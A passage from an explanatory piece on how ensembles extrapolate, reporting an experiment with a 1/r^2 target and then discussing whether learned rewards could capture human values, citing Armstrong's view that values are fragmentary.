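Another of their experiments tests the value of a good feature more directly. The target was 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. One ensemble received only r as input, so direction could not affect its predictions. Its error was about 0.05 at unseen angles but 4.88 at unseen distances, twice the 2.42 of an ordinary ensemble. The correct feature removed the need to extrapolate across angles but did not help the ensemble extrapolate along r.

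The chirp is a valid counterexample to the claim that distant answers are always uncertain. It is weaker evidence about learned rewards, because the researchers chose a target with a short exact formula and gave the search every operation it needed. Physics has many real targets like this, but Armstrong doubts that human values are among them, since he sees values as fragments from many situations, often contradictory, rather than parts of one well-defined function. If he is right, there may be no exact rule behind people's judgements for a search to find, even with unlimited data and a complete list of operations.
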